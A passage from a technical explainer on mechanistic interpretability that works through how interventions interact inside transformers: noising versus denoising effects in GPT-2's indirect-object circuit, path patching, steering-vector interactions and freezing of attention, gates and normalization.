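| Previous-token (2) | Copy information about a name to the token after it | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
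| Duplicate-token (3) | Detect that a name has appeared before | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.18 to 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Induction (4) | Detect the repeat by another route, using the previous-token heads | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.06 | 0.11 to 1.08 |
| S-inhibition (4) | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (the subject, S) | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.38 to 1.24 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
| Name movers (3) | Copy the remaining name to the end | 0.82 to 2.58 | −2.28 to −0.44 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
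| Backup name movers (8) | Contribute more when the name movers are gone | −0.36 to 0.48 | −0.37 to 0.18 | −0.36 to 0.34 |
| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to | −1.61 to −0.85 | 0.02 to 0.37 | −1.25 to −0.83 |

The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero) has the highest PIE of all 144 heads. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because its INT is −2.281. It ranks twelfth by NIE. Another name mover, L9H6, ranks second by PIE but 142nd by NIE, with an NIE of −0.473. An experimenter who used only noising would conclude that L9H6 harms the model's performance.

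The nine heads that detect the repeated name (previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads) have the opposite problem. Their PIE is close to zero because the corrupted prompt contains no repeat, so the later heads cannot use the output of one restored detector. Nearly all of their NIE is INT, as with the protein that needs the drug. Ranking by NIE puts all nine in the top 26, while ranking by PIE puts only one there.

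The PIE varies a lot across prompt pairs, and for 22 of the 26 heads its standard deviation is larger than its average. Calculating a PIE or an INT also requires a real second prompt. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by substituting average activations, which no prompt produces, so their ablations don't define either quantity.

### How large can the interaction be?

Let δM be the change in M's output between the two prompts, δB the change in what its bypass carries, and Ψ the function that the rest of the network computes from the residual stream. The four runs put the residual stream at the corners of a parallelogram. One pair of sides switches M, and the other pair switches the bypass. The PIE is the change in Ψ along one of the M sides, and the NIE is the change along the opposite side. They differ only if Ψ's slope in the M direction changes as the bypass changes, and a second derivative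 measures this. Adding up that second derivative over the whole parallelogram gives the same formula as for the remaining interaction after an additive-forecast replacement:

INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB,

where H̄ is again the averaged matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), this time of Ψ. The size of INT is therefore at most the length of δM, times the length of δB, times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram.

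Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how INT depends on distance by gradually moving the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when δB and the average curvature stay about the same.

The formula also suggests that noising and denoising should agree more closely when the two prompts are similar. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by NIE and by PIE and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order.

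| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word replaces an occupation | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (complete a range of years) | The first year now ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

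The rank correlation fell to 0.15 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 on the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. But it doesn't measure how large the interactions are. Most heads have little effect on any one task, so small differences can reorder them and lower the correlation even if the important heads keep their places.

Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the total effect on gender bias was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, although the network is nonlinear. Similar prompts may also explain this result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the paired prompts in one of the datasets differ only in a pronoun, which keeps δM and δB small.

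The same mathematics applies to two steering vectors. If an experimenter adds s × v and t × w to the residual stream at the same place, then

interaction = s × t × vᵀ H̄ w,

where H̄ is now the average over the parallelogram that the two additions span. For small doses, H̄ barely changes, so the interaction shrinks with the product of the doses, faster than either separate effect. Even large doses produce little interaction if the remaining layers are nearly linear over that region. A small interaction at low doses is therefore weak evidence against a gate.

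Whether two interventions interact also depends on which directions the later layers combine. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) steered four models toward pairs of attributes, chosen from output language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests. Adding two vectors could work when each was added at its own best layer. The paper suggests that the vectors may not have interfered because they were nearly perpendicular. But perpendicular vectors can still interact. For example, if the later layers multiply the first two coordinates of the residual stream, unit vectors v and w along those coordinates are perpendicular, yet vᵀ H̄ w is 1. The paper reports that joint steering succeeded, which doesn't establish that the interaction was zero.

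### Can any component be measured on its own?

One objection to noising is that it can never isolate a component in a transformer. The argument comes from work on path-specific effects, which are the effects of a cause along some routes but not others. Suppose a treatment changes a variable L, and L affects the outcome both through M and by another route. Measuring only the route through M would require L to have its treated value on that route and its untreated value on the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their testimony. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that, if there are no hidden variables, researchers can identify a path-specific effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. In a transformer, the residual stream entering M's layer is always a recanting witness, because it both feeds M and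 continues past it.

The objection is weaker for a network than for a drug trial. A patient can't be both treated and untreated, but an experimenter can run a network twice, copy activations between the runs, and measure both the NIE and the PIE. Interpreting them is still a problem. INT belongs to M and its bypass jointly, but noising M assigns all of it to M. Noising the bypass instead would assign all of it to the bypass, so adding the two results would count it twice.

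Denoising leaves INT out, but on the indirect-object task it makes most of the heads that detect the repeated name look useless. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report INT as diagnostic information instead of trying to eliminate it. Their argument follows *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which made the same case in medicine, where researchers often treat this interaction as a nuisance.

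The GPT-2 results support this position, because the sign of INT is mostly consistent within groups that Wang and colleagues had identified by other means. But those groups were already known, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that INT would be hard to interpret in a model whose functions are spread more widely across its components. INT also can't locate an interaction by layer, because Ψ includes everything above M, from the next MLP to the final normalization.

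### Interactions between components

A head's INT doesn't show which other components it interacts with, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured cross-interactions, written xINT, by noising two components together:

NIE(A and B together) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B).

The cross-interaction is also the change in A's NIE from ablating B. It has the opposite sign to the four-run interaction for the same two ablations, because the NIE is positive when the output drops.

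A and B can be groups of heads. For the 26 circuit heads and the 118 others, xINT is −2.52, which is why noising all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by less than noising the circuit alone (3.68 logits against 4.75). This is probably because noising every head leaves almost no information about the original names, so the logit difference ends near zero, while noising only the circuit pushes it below zero.

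Cross-interactions also show that INT is a limited guide to how much a head would matter without the name movers. Four of the backup heads behave like name movers and have a negative INT. Ablating the name movers changed the NIE of three of them by less than 0.02, even though their negative INT seems to suggest that they would matter more without the name movers. The NIE of the backup head L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT is only −0.07.

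The NIE of the negative name mover L10H7 rose by 1.52 logits, from −1.25 to +0.27, while no backup head's NIE changed by more than 0.60. Much of the compensation for the lost name movers therefore seems to come from L10H7 no longer lowering the right name's score. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup group had a higher NIE than the name movers (0.74 versus 0.14), but that the order reversed when they also held sampled sets of later components at their clean values.

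Heads with the same sign of INT can also have opposite relationships with a third head. The heads that detect the repeated name and the negative name movers all have a positive INT. All 36 pairs of a detecting head and an S-inhibition head have a negative cross-interaction, because neither head is useful without the other. All eight pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head have a positive cross-interaction, because the negative name movers do less harm when S-inhibition is gone.

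Testing every combination is rarely possible. The effect of noising a large set of heads includes interaction terms for triples and larger groups as well as pairs, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets of two or more.

### Interactions between interventions

An interaction between two interventions uses the same arithmetic as INT and xINT, but the experimenter changes different things:

| Interaction | What changes | Baseline | Example |
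|---|---|---|---|
| INT | One component and its bypass, between two prompts | Corrupted prompt | L9H9: −2.281 |
| xINT | Two components, from clean to corrupted activations | Clean prompt | L8H6 and L5H5: −0.503 |
| Between interventions | A and B, with the prompt fixed | Unmodified run | Delivery robot: −1.5 |

A head with a large INT may play no part in the interaction between two particular steering vectors, because INT depends on what changes between the two prompts. To find a mediator's role in the interaction between A and B, the experimenter has to measure the mediator under A and B.

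M00, M10, M01 and M11 are the activations of a chosen mediator in the four runs, and M* = M10 + M01 − M00 is its additive forecast. Y11(M*) is the output of the double run with the mediator set to M*, and the same notation applies to the other runs and mediator values. The total interaction splits exactly into three parts. In this invented example, the four ordinary outputs are 0, 2, 1 and 1.8, so the total interaction is −1.2.

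| Part of the interaction | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arises without any change in M | Y11(M00) − Y10(M00) − Y01(M00) + Y00 | 2.2 − 1.6 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.3 |
| Already present in M's activation | Y11(M11) − Y11(M*) | 1.8 − 2.6 = −0.8 |
| Arises when later layers process M's additive changes | The rest | −1.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = −0.1 |

Computing the split takes eight runs: the usual four, three with M frozen at M00, and one with M set to M*. If M is the gate's output in the gating robot, the three parts are 0, −1.5 and 0. If M is a component in the output-stage robot that neither intervention affects, they are −1.5, 0 and 0.

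In the invented example, freezing alone would attribute −0.9 to M, combining the second and third parts. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in surveys about political candidates. Voters who learn a candidate's race may infer the candidate's party. Researchers can tell voters the party and see how much the effect of race changes, but without further assumptions that change mixes the indirect effect through party with an interaction between race and party.

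With several mediators, the parts of the interaction that they carry can overlap. Suppose that replacing one head's activation with its forecast removes −0.5 of the interaction, replacing another's also removes −0.5, and replacing both removes −0.6. Replacing the heads one after another makes their shares add up to −0.6, but the first head replaced gets −0.5 and the second gets −0.1. Starting with the head that comes earlier in the network gives it credit for anything it passes to the later one.

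The nearest published method may be the one in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, which extends an earlier method for splitting an exposure's effect into parts due to mediation and interaction. It covers one exposure and its mediators, so it would need adapting for two interventions. The share of the effect assigned to a mediating component also combines all of that component's paths to the output, and separating them requires path-specific tests.

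## How can path patching find where two influences meet?

A change to one component can reach the output by many paths. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen path, such as the connection from one attention head to another.

### One sender and one receiver

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to work out which heads feed which others on the John-and-Mary task. The sender is the component whose output changes, and the receiver is the component that reads the change. The method takes four forward passes:

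1. Run a counterfactual prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the original prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output from pass 1 and every other head frozen at its value from pass 2. Save what the receiver computes from this altered input.
4. Run the original prompt once more, setting only the receiver to its saved value and letting everything above it respond.

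The effect of the route from sender to receiver is the logit difference in pass 4 minus the logit difference in pass 2. The other heads are frozen in pass 3, so the change can't reach the receiver through them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. One of their examples is a small network with two components, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream. The first component adds f₀(x) to x, and the second adds its own output to that sum. An input can therefore reach the output by four routes, and they gave each route its own copy of the input:

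output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use what f₀ writes, a researcher puts a counterfactual input into x₃ and leaves the other copies alone. If the claim is right, the output won't change. (When the claim concerns a whole component instead of a route, this test measures the component's NIE.)

Claims about routes are often only partly right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the textbook account of two heads that continue repeated phrases in a two-layer model. This account names one route into each of the heads' inputs. Those routes explained 28.2% of the heads' effect, and adding further routes raised the figure to 73.5%. On this scale, 0% is as bad as claiming that the heads don't matter, and 100% is a perfect match to the original model's loss.

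### Two changes into one receiver

To find where two interventions meet, an experimenter can send both changes to the same receiver. Let ΔA and ΔB be the vectors that A and B add to the residual stream, x the baseline stream entering receiver r, and r(x) what r writes after reading x through its own normalization. With every other head and MLP frozen at baseline,

interaction at r = r(x + ΔA + ΔB) − r(x + ΔA) − r(x + ΔB) + r(x).

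The changes add exactly in the receiver's input, so any interaction in what it writes must arise inside the receiver.

The closest published version is in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), which considers two changed messages entering one component. For small changes, their interaction in the output approximately follows the same second-derivative formula as INT, with the derivatives taken at the component's input. The rest of the network can respond to the changes, so the result also includes interactions that arise above that component. Tan and colleagues use the formula to motivate a method for finding circuits, and the formula may be inaccurate for strong steering vectors.

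Using two senders requires changing the original recipe to freeze the MLPs in pass 3. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs and normalizations in that pass, as did *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) in GPT-2 Medium. With two senders, a recomputed MLP below the receiver could combine the two changes, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the interaction to the receiver.

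The whole search looks like this:

```
run the baseline; save the stream x[r] entering each receiver r,
    what r writes, and the final stream x_final

# 1. Screen every receiver above both interventions
for each receiver r:
    w00 = r(x[r])
    w10 = r(x[r] + dA)
    w01 = r(x[r] + dB)
    w11 = r(x[r] + dA + dB)
    interaction[r] = w11 - w10 - w01 + w00

# 2. Check whether the interaction affects the output
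for each receiver r whose interaction exceeds the controls:
    Y_joint    = run the baseline with r's output set to w11
    Y_additive = run the baseline with r's output set to w10 + w01 - w00
    effect[r]  = Y_joint - Y_additive

# 3. Use only the direct paths to the output
direct = out(x_final + dA + dB) - out(x_final + dA)
         - out(x_final + dB) + out(x_final)
```

The screen takes about as much compute as three forward passes on top of the baseline, however many receivers there are. Frozen receivers can't affect one another, so one pass can cover them all. Step 2 takes two runs per receiver. If both interventions act below the first layer of GPT-2 small, checking all 144 heads and 12 MLPs takes 4 + 2 × 156 = 316 runs per prompt, while checking a shortlist of ten takes 24. Each control vector that replaces B adds two passes to the screen. If A and B are patches from other prompts,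 each of those prompts requires a run too.

Freezing also blocks any influence that earlier layers must process before the receiver can use it. If the delivery robot's layer 8 has to turn a change into a charging signal before the gate in layer 14 can read it, the screen will miss the gate. To include such indirect routes, the experimenter can run A and B separately without freezing anything and save the streams x10 and x01 entering each receiver. The receiver then reads the additive forecast, x10 + x01 − x00, instead of x + ΔA + ΔB. Any interaction in the receiver's output still arises inside the receiver, but the result no longer shows which routes the changes took.

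### What the search can miss or misread

Researchers often build circuits backwards, one sender at a time. *Circuit Component Reuse* first looked for heads that affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. This kind of search could discard the robot's gate, which may write nothing under either change alone. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports real cases on the John-and-Mary task. Three heads, including the name mover L9H9, had almost no effect when patched individually but contributed substantially in pairs. The screen should therefore rank receivers by their interaction, regardless of how they respond to each change alone.

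A large interaction still doesn't show that the receiver is specific to A and B. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied models that switch answers when the prompt suggests a particular letter. Some heads ("readers") attend to the suggested letter, and later heads ("writers") pass its influence on. Replacing the outputs of three early readers with values from a prompt without the suggestion reversed 17 of 76 switched answers. Replacing those of three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10, but freezing the writers reduced that to 3. The writers were evidently passing on the effects of many heads, so the route through them wasn't specific to the readers. A two-sender search needs the same kind of control, with unrelated senders feeding the same receiver.

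Two influences can also share a receiver and barely interact. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carry two signals to the name movers, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues made prompts that reversed either signal or both, and patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each prompt. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, −0.99 with the position reversed, 1.77 with the name reversed and −3.16 with both reversed. The interaction is −3.16 + 0.99 − 1.77 + 3.55 = −0.39, compared with separate effects of −4.54 for position and −1.78 for name.

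Wang and colleagues didn't use path patching for this experiment because the later name movers depend on the earlier ones, and freezing would have removed that dependence. The two-sender screen has the same limit, so it finds interactions inside single receivers but can miss those that need several receivers to respond to one another.

### The direct path to the output

Step 3 of the search lets both changes skip every later head and MLP. For vectors added to the residual stream, it needs no new runs beyond the baseline, because the experimenter can add the vectors to the saved final stream and compute the output stage four times. The logit difference can then show an interaction only if the final normalization creates one. This separates the two delivery robots:

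| Routes that carry both changes | Output-stage robot | Gating robot |
|---|---|---|
| Into the layer-14 receiver only, measuring what it writes | 0 | −1.5 |
| Directly to the output only | −1.5 | 0 |

The direct-path result can differ from the output stage's share of the full interaction. In an ordinary double run, later layers respond to A and B and alter the final vector's length, which changes the division. Applying the earlier accounting procedure to the four real final vectors gives the output stage's actual share.

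Sinii and colleagues ran a similar test on one vector at a time. They trained a vector at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with only one block above it, to improve the model's accuracy in mathematics. When they added the vector after that block, so that it could only take the direct path, accuracy fell to about the level of a vector trained for the last layer. When they added it after the block's attention heads but before its MLP, it kept over half its benefit. Supplying it to one head's value input, which determines what the head copies, restored the rest.

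The vector therefore works partly through the direct path and partly through the MLP, and it barely changes where the heads attend. Two vectors like this would most likely meet in the last MLP or the output stage. The result of the same test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less clear, because no single head could close the gap.

### Why the routes don't add up

It is tempting to measure every route separately and treat the results as shares of the total. The gating robot shows why this fails. Suppose its layer-14 receiver writes −0.75 × a × b, where a and b are the charging and delivery changes it reads. A sends a = 2 and B sends b = 1, each to the receiver and directly to the output:

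A (2) ──→ output; A ──→ receiver ──→ output

B (1) ──→ output; B ──→ receiver ──→ output

With all four routes on, the receiver writes −1.5 and the logit difference is 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5. The table gives three reasonable ways to measure each route's contribution.

| Route | On alone, from baseline | Lost when switched off in the double run | Average over all orders of switching on |
|---|---|---|---|
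| A → output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B → output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A → receiver | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| B → receiver | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Switching the routes on one at a time leaves out the −1.5, and switching them off one at a time counts it twice, as with denoising and noising. Only the last column sums to the actual change. Its entries are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors.

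*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a route's effect can depend on which other routes are patched. In a network with k routes, there are 2^(k−1) combinations of the others. The robot has four routes, so each route has eight combinations. The route from A to the receiver has an effect of 0 in four of them and −1.5 in the other four.

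Their toy network computes d = a + b − ab. When both inputs are 1, this is the two-rocks case, so patching from the full network gives each input a contribution of zero. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the gradients along each route and accumulate the product as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. This gives each input a contribution of 0.5. Contributions calculated this way always sum to the total change in output, and on linear networks they match those from path patching.

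A complete sum accounts for the total effect, but it can hide an interaction. Each route into the robot's receiver would also be assigned −0.75 if the routes acted independently and each lowered the logit difference by 0.75. An experimenter needs the four-run comparison at the receiver to tell these cases apart.

Interactions at different places don't have to sum either. A third robot could have both the gate and the output-stage robot's doubling of the final vector's length. Each would produce an interaction of −1.5 on its own. Together they give a logit difference of (2 + 1 − 1.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, so the interaction is 0.75 − 3 = −2.25 rather than the sum of −3, because the final division also halves the gate's output.

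In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. When they flipped the model's internal copy of this bit, the model's next prediction usually followed from the flipped value. They scored this as the share of predictions that followed the flipped bit minus the share that followed the original.

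In one version of the task, much of the effect passed through four attention links. The table shows the average drop in score from blocking each link alone, and the further drop from blocking it when the other three were already blocked.

| Link into the next prediction | Blocked alone | Blocked after the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, from the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 22, from the hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
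| Layer 23, from the hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| Layer 25, from the hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Sum | 0.472 | 0.664 |

Blocking all four links lowered the score by 0.532, which matches neither sum. The layer-23 link looks least important when blocked alone but second most important when the others are already blocked.

### Adding a steering vector and removing it later

Shih and colleagues also tested how long a model depends on a steering vector. They used function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. Adding one can make the model perform the task even when the examples in the prompt are scrambled.

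The removal test added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. Everything the layers in between had written in response stayed in the residual stream. If those layers had already turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction.

They used four word tasks to make eight vectors for each of two models, and seven per model had a clear effect. In all fourteen cases, early removal eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of it survived only when removal happened at blocks 22 to 24 or later in Qwen2.5-7B (28 blocks total), and at blocks 18 to 25 or later in Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks total).

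The direct path doesn't seem to explain this dependence. On a scale where 1 is the gain from restoring the correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer, ordinary steering scored 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama, while adding the vector only after the final block scored −0.03 and 0.06. Shih and colleagues call this group of tests inconclusive because a numerical check narrowly failed. The check was on the length of a different control vector, so the direct-path scores may still be sound, but the paper's conclusions don't rely on them.

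The results suggest that later blocks keep reading the vector itself from the residual stream. With two such vectors, many blocks could then read both, and a late block would be a plausible place for them to meet.

The experiment doesn't show where the two influences meet, because it used one vector at a time. Suppose a gate in block 12 combined two vectors and wrote a signal that controlled how block 22 used them. Removing the vectors at block 15 would eliminate their effects and the interaction. The interaction would therefore depend on late blocks, even though it began in block 12.

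Subtracting a vector may also do more than undo its addition. If the layers in between had already cancelled 30% of the vector, subtracting all of it would leave 30% pointing in the opposite direction. In the settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, the vectors were 77 times as long as the model's natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. A 30% leftover in Qwen would be about 23 times as long as the natural change.

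The task effect's late survival is also hard to interpret, because comparison vectors affected the answer in later blocks, starting at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. The paper describes these depths as similar to those at which the task effect survived, although the ranges don't overlap. At least by the later blocks, then, a surviving effect is weak evidence of a task-specific representation.

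To adapt the test for two vectors, an experimenter could subtract, at block L, whatever had been added earlier in each of the four runs. Subtracting fixed vectors creates no interaction at that point. If the interaction survived subtraction at block 15 while the single effects disappeared, blocks below 15 must have combined the vectors' influences in some lasting form. If the interaction disappeared along with the single effects, the vectors could have met either early or late. The experimenter could then add both vectors for the first time at block 15, after checking that each still has its usual effect there. An interaction of the same size would show that the earlier blocks aren't needed to produce it.

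## Which operation inside a layer combines the two influences?

Path patching can narrow the search to one attention head or MLP, but each contains several operations that could combine the two influences. To find which operation does, an experimenter can hold one operation's output fixed while the others respond normally.

An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from every position it can read. The dot product of the query with a position's key is that position's attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head copies a third vector, the value, from each position.

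Edin and colleagues point to three multiplications in a transformer layer: queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two branches of a gated MLP. The softmax, the activation function and the layer's normalizations can also create an interaction because they are nonlinear.

### Gate and content

Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies a gate, φ(g), by a content value, c. Here φ is an activation function, and g and c are different weighted sums of the same normalized vector. Suppose the gate and content are both 1 at baseline, A adds 1 to the gate, and B adds 2 to the content.

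| Run | Gate | Content | Output | Output with gate frozen at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. With the gate frozen at its baseline value, it is 3 − 1 − 3 + 1 = 0.

A real intervention usually changes both branches. Let G and c be the baseline gate and content, G_A and c_A the changes that A makes to them, and G_B and c_B the changes that B makes. If the changes add within each branch, the double run gives (G + G_A + G_B)(c + c_A + c_B). Subtracting the single runs and adding the baseline cancels every term except two:

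interaction = G_A × c_B + G_B × c_A.

Each remaining term multiplies one intervention's change to the gate by the other's change to the content. Because φ is nonlinear, the gate's change under both interventions may differ from the sum of its changes under each alone. That difference, multiplied by the content in the run with both interventions, gives a third term.

The gate and content branches have different effects. If φ is ReLU, g = −1 and c = 3 give an output of 0 because a negative gate input turns the neuron off, but g = 3 and c = −1 give −3 because negative content only reverses the output's sign. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, shows that swapping the branches generally changes the output unless φ is linear. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study gated MLPs without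 φ, and *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. In a layer without φ, the two-term formula holds at any dose as long as the normalization is fixed.

First-order approximations leave out this interaction. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a small steering change affects a gated MLP by adding its effect through the gate to its effect through the content. For the double run above, this gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 instead of 6. The missing 2 is the interaction, which is part of the formula's second-order remainder.

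### Where a head looks and what it copies

In an attention head, the attention weights act as the gate and the values as the content. Suppose A makes a head attend more to a certain token, and B changes what the head copies from that token. The token has little weight without A, so B's change has much more effect when A is also applied, and the two effects don't add. If the experimenter freezes the attention pattern at baseline, A can't change the weights and the interaction disappears.

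Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, give the formula for this interaction:

interaction = Σ (p′ⱼ − pⱼ) × εⱼ,

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the weights on token j without and with A, and εⱼ is B's change to that token's value.

One experiment on two small Qwen2.5 models replaced the keys and values in part of a prompt with those from another prompt. Replacing keys changes which positions a head attends to, and replacing values changes what it copies. The effect of replacing both on the model's preference for an answer was then predicted in two ways, by adding the separate effects and by also including their interaction. Including the interaction reduced the average error at least ninefold in all six settings, and in one it fell from 0.108 to 0.008. The interaction calculated inside the edited layer had a correlation of at least 0.997 with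 the four-run interaction in the output.

The attention layer created nearly all of the interaction in these experiments, partly because they applied both edits to that layer, one to the keys and the other to the values. The effects of two steering vectors may not separate as cleanly into keys and values.

The formula also gives a reason to expect less interaction of this kind from steering vectors, which experimenters often add at every token. If B changes every token's value by the same amount, the interaction is zero, because the attention weights sum to 1 and moving attention between tokens doesn't change how much of B the head copies. Normalization makes the changes somewhat unequal, and they can diverge further in later layers, so this argument applies best to the first attention layer after the injection.

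An experimenter can also test the two roles directly. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) studies tokens that receive a large share of attention. It replaces such a token's value while keeping the attention pattern, and separately removes attention to the token while leaving the values unchanged.

### Scores, curves and normalization

A and B can interact in the attention pattern. If A changes the query and B changes a key, the attention score gains an extra term equal to the dot product of the two changes. The score is linear in the query and in the key, so it can be split exactly into a sum of terms. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) divides the query and the key each into an average part and a token-specific part, which gives four terms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits scores into contributions from many pairs of smaller components.

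The softmax can create an interaction even when the changes to the scores add. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens with a value of 1, and almost no weight to a third token with a value of 0. Ablating the score of one of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Edin and colleagues found cases resembling this in every input they tested, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset, so such interactions are too common to be good evidence of competing drives.

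Huang and colleagues measured the softmax's contribution in another way. Many models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key, some pairs faster than others. They rotated the fast pairs in the keys, the medium-speed pairs, or both, as if the tokens had moved. The changes in attention scores added exactly, so any interaction in the head's output came from the softmax. The interaction was 3% to 9% as long as the head's response to both rotations together for a shift of 16 positions, and 16% to 27% as long for a shift of 128.

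An ordinary MLP has no separate gate, but its activation function can do a similar job. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) writes common activation functions as x × σ(x), where x is the neuron's input. For ReLU, σ(x) is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Holding σ(x) fixed makes the neuron linear.

Like the final normalization, those inside a layer create interactions through division, but their effects are harder to predict because more computation follows. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed four selected coordinates at the attention inputs of two models, with and without freezing the normalization's denominator. In the smaller model, freezing raised the average score on four tasks from 4.49% to 15.23%. In the larger one, it lowered the score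 from 28.91% to 22.27%. Letting the denominator change therefore worsened the damage in the smaller model and reduced it in the larger one.

### Freezing one operation at a time

During the baseline run, the experimenter saves each normalization's denominator, each head's attention pattern, and each neuron's gate (or σ(x) in an ordinary MLP) at the layer being tested. They then repeat all four runs with one of these held at its baseline value and recalculate the interaction. Freezing only the double run would change its output without changing the forecast, so the result would no longer measure an interaction.

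The rest of the layer has to keep running. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in a diffusion model, freezes the attention weights but lets the values respond to changes in their input. In each LayerNorm, it freezes only the denominator. To separate the query–key product's contribution from the softmax's, the experimenter can replace the scores in the double run with their additive forecast. Any interaction left in the attention pattern then comes from the softmax.

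Freezing all the nonlinear operations at once is a useful check on the code. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) shows that an attention block becomes completely linear once its pattern is fixed. If the experimenter freezes the patterns, gates and normalizations in every layer above the interventions, along with the final normalization, the interaction in the logit difference must be zero apart from rounding error, and any other result points to a bug.

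This also means that some existing circuit diagrams cannot show two changes interacting. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds its attribution graphs with normalization, attention and the MLP nonlinearities held constant. The graphs can trace how one change spreads, but the computation they describe is linear, so the effects of two changes always add.

Freezing a gate at baseline shows that the interaction depends on the gate responding, but not which intervention it has to respond to. To find out, the experimenter can let the gate respond to one intervention at a time. For the gate to respond only to A, both runs that include A use the gate values from the run with A alone, while the baseline run and the run with B alone use the baseline values.

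Suppose the gate and the content are again 1 at baseline. A adds 1 to both, while B subtracts 0.5 from the gate and adds 2 to the content.

| Gate value used | Outputs: neither, A, B, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Each run's own | 1, 4, 1.5, 6 | 1.5 |
| Baseline in every run | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| Follows A only | 1, 4, 3, 8 | 2 |
| Follows B only | 1, 2, 1.5, 2 | −0.5 |

The last two rows are the two terms of the earlier formula, and they sum to the full interaction of 1.5. If the gate had an interaction of its own, the sum would fall short of the full interaction by the third term. In the delivery robot, the delivery drive controls the gate, so letting the gate respond only to the delivery intervention would preserve the whole interaction of −1.5, and letting it respond only to the charging intervention would remove it.

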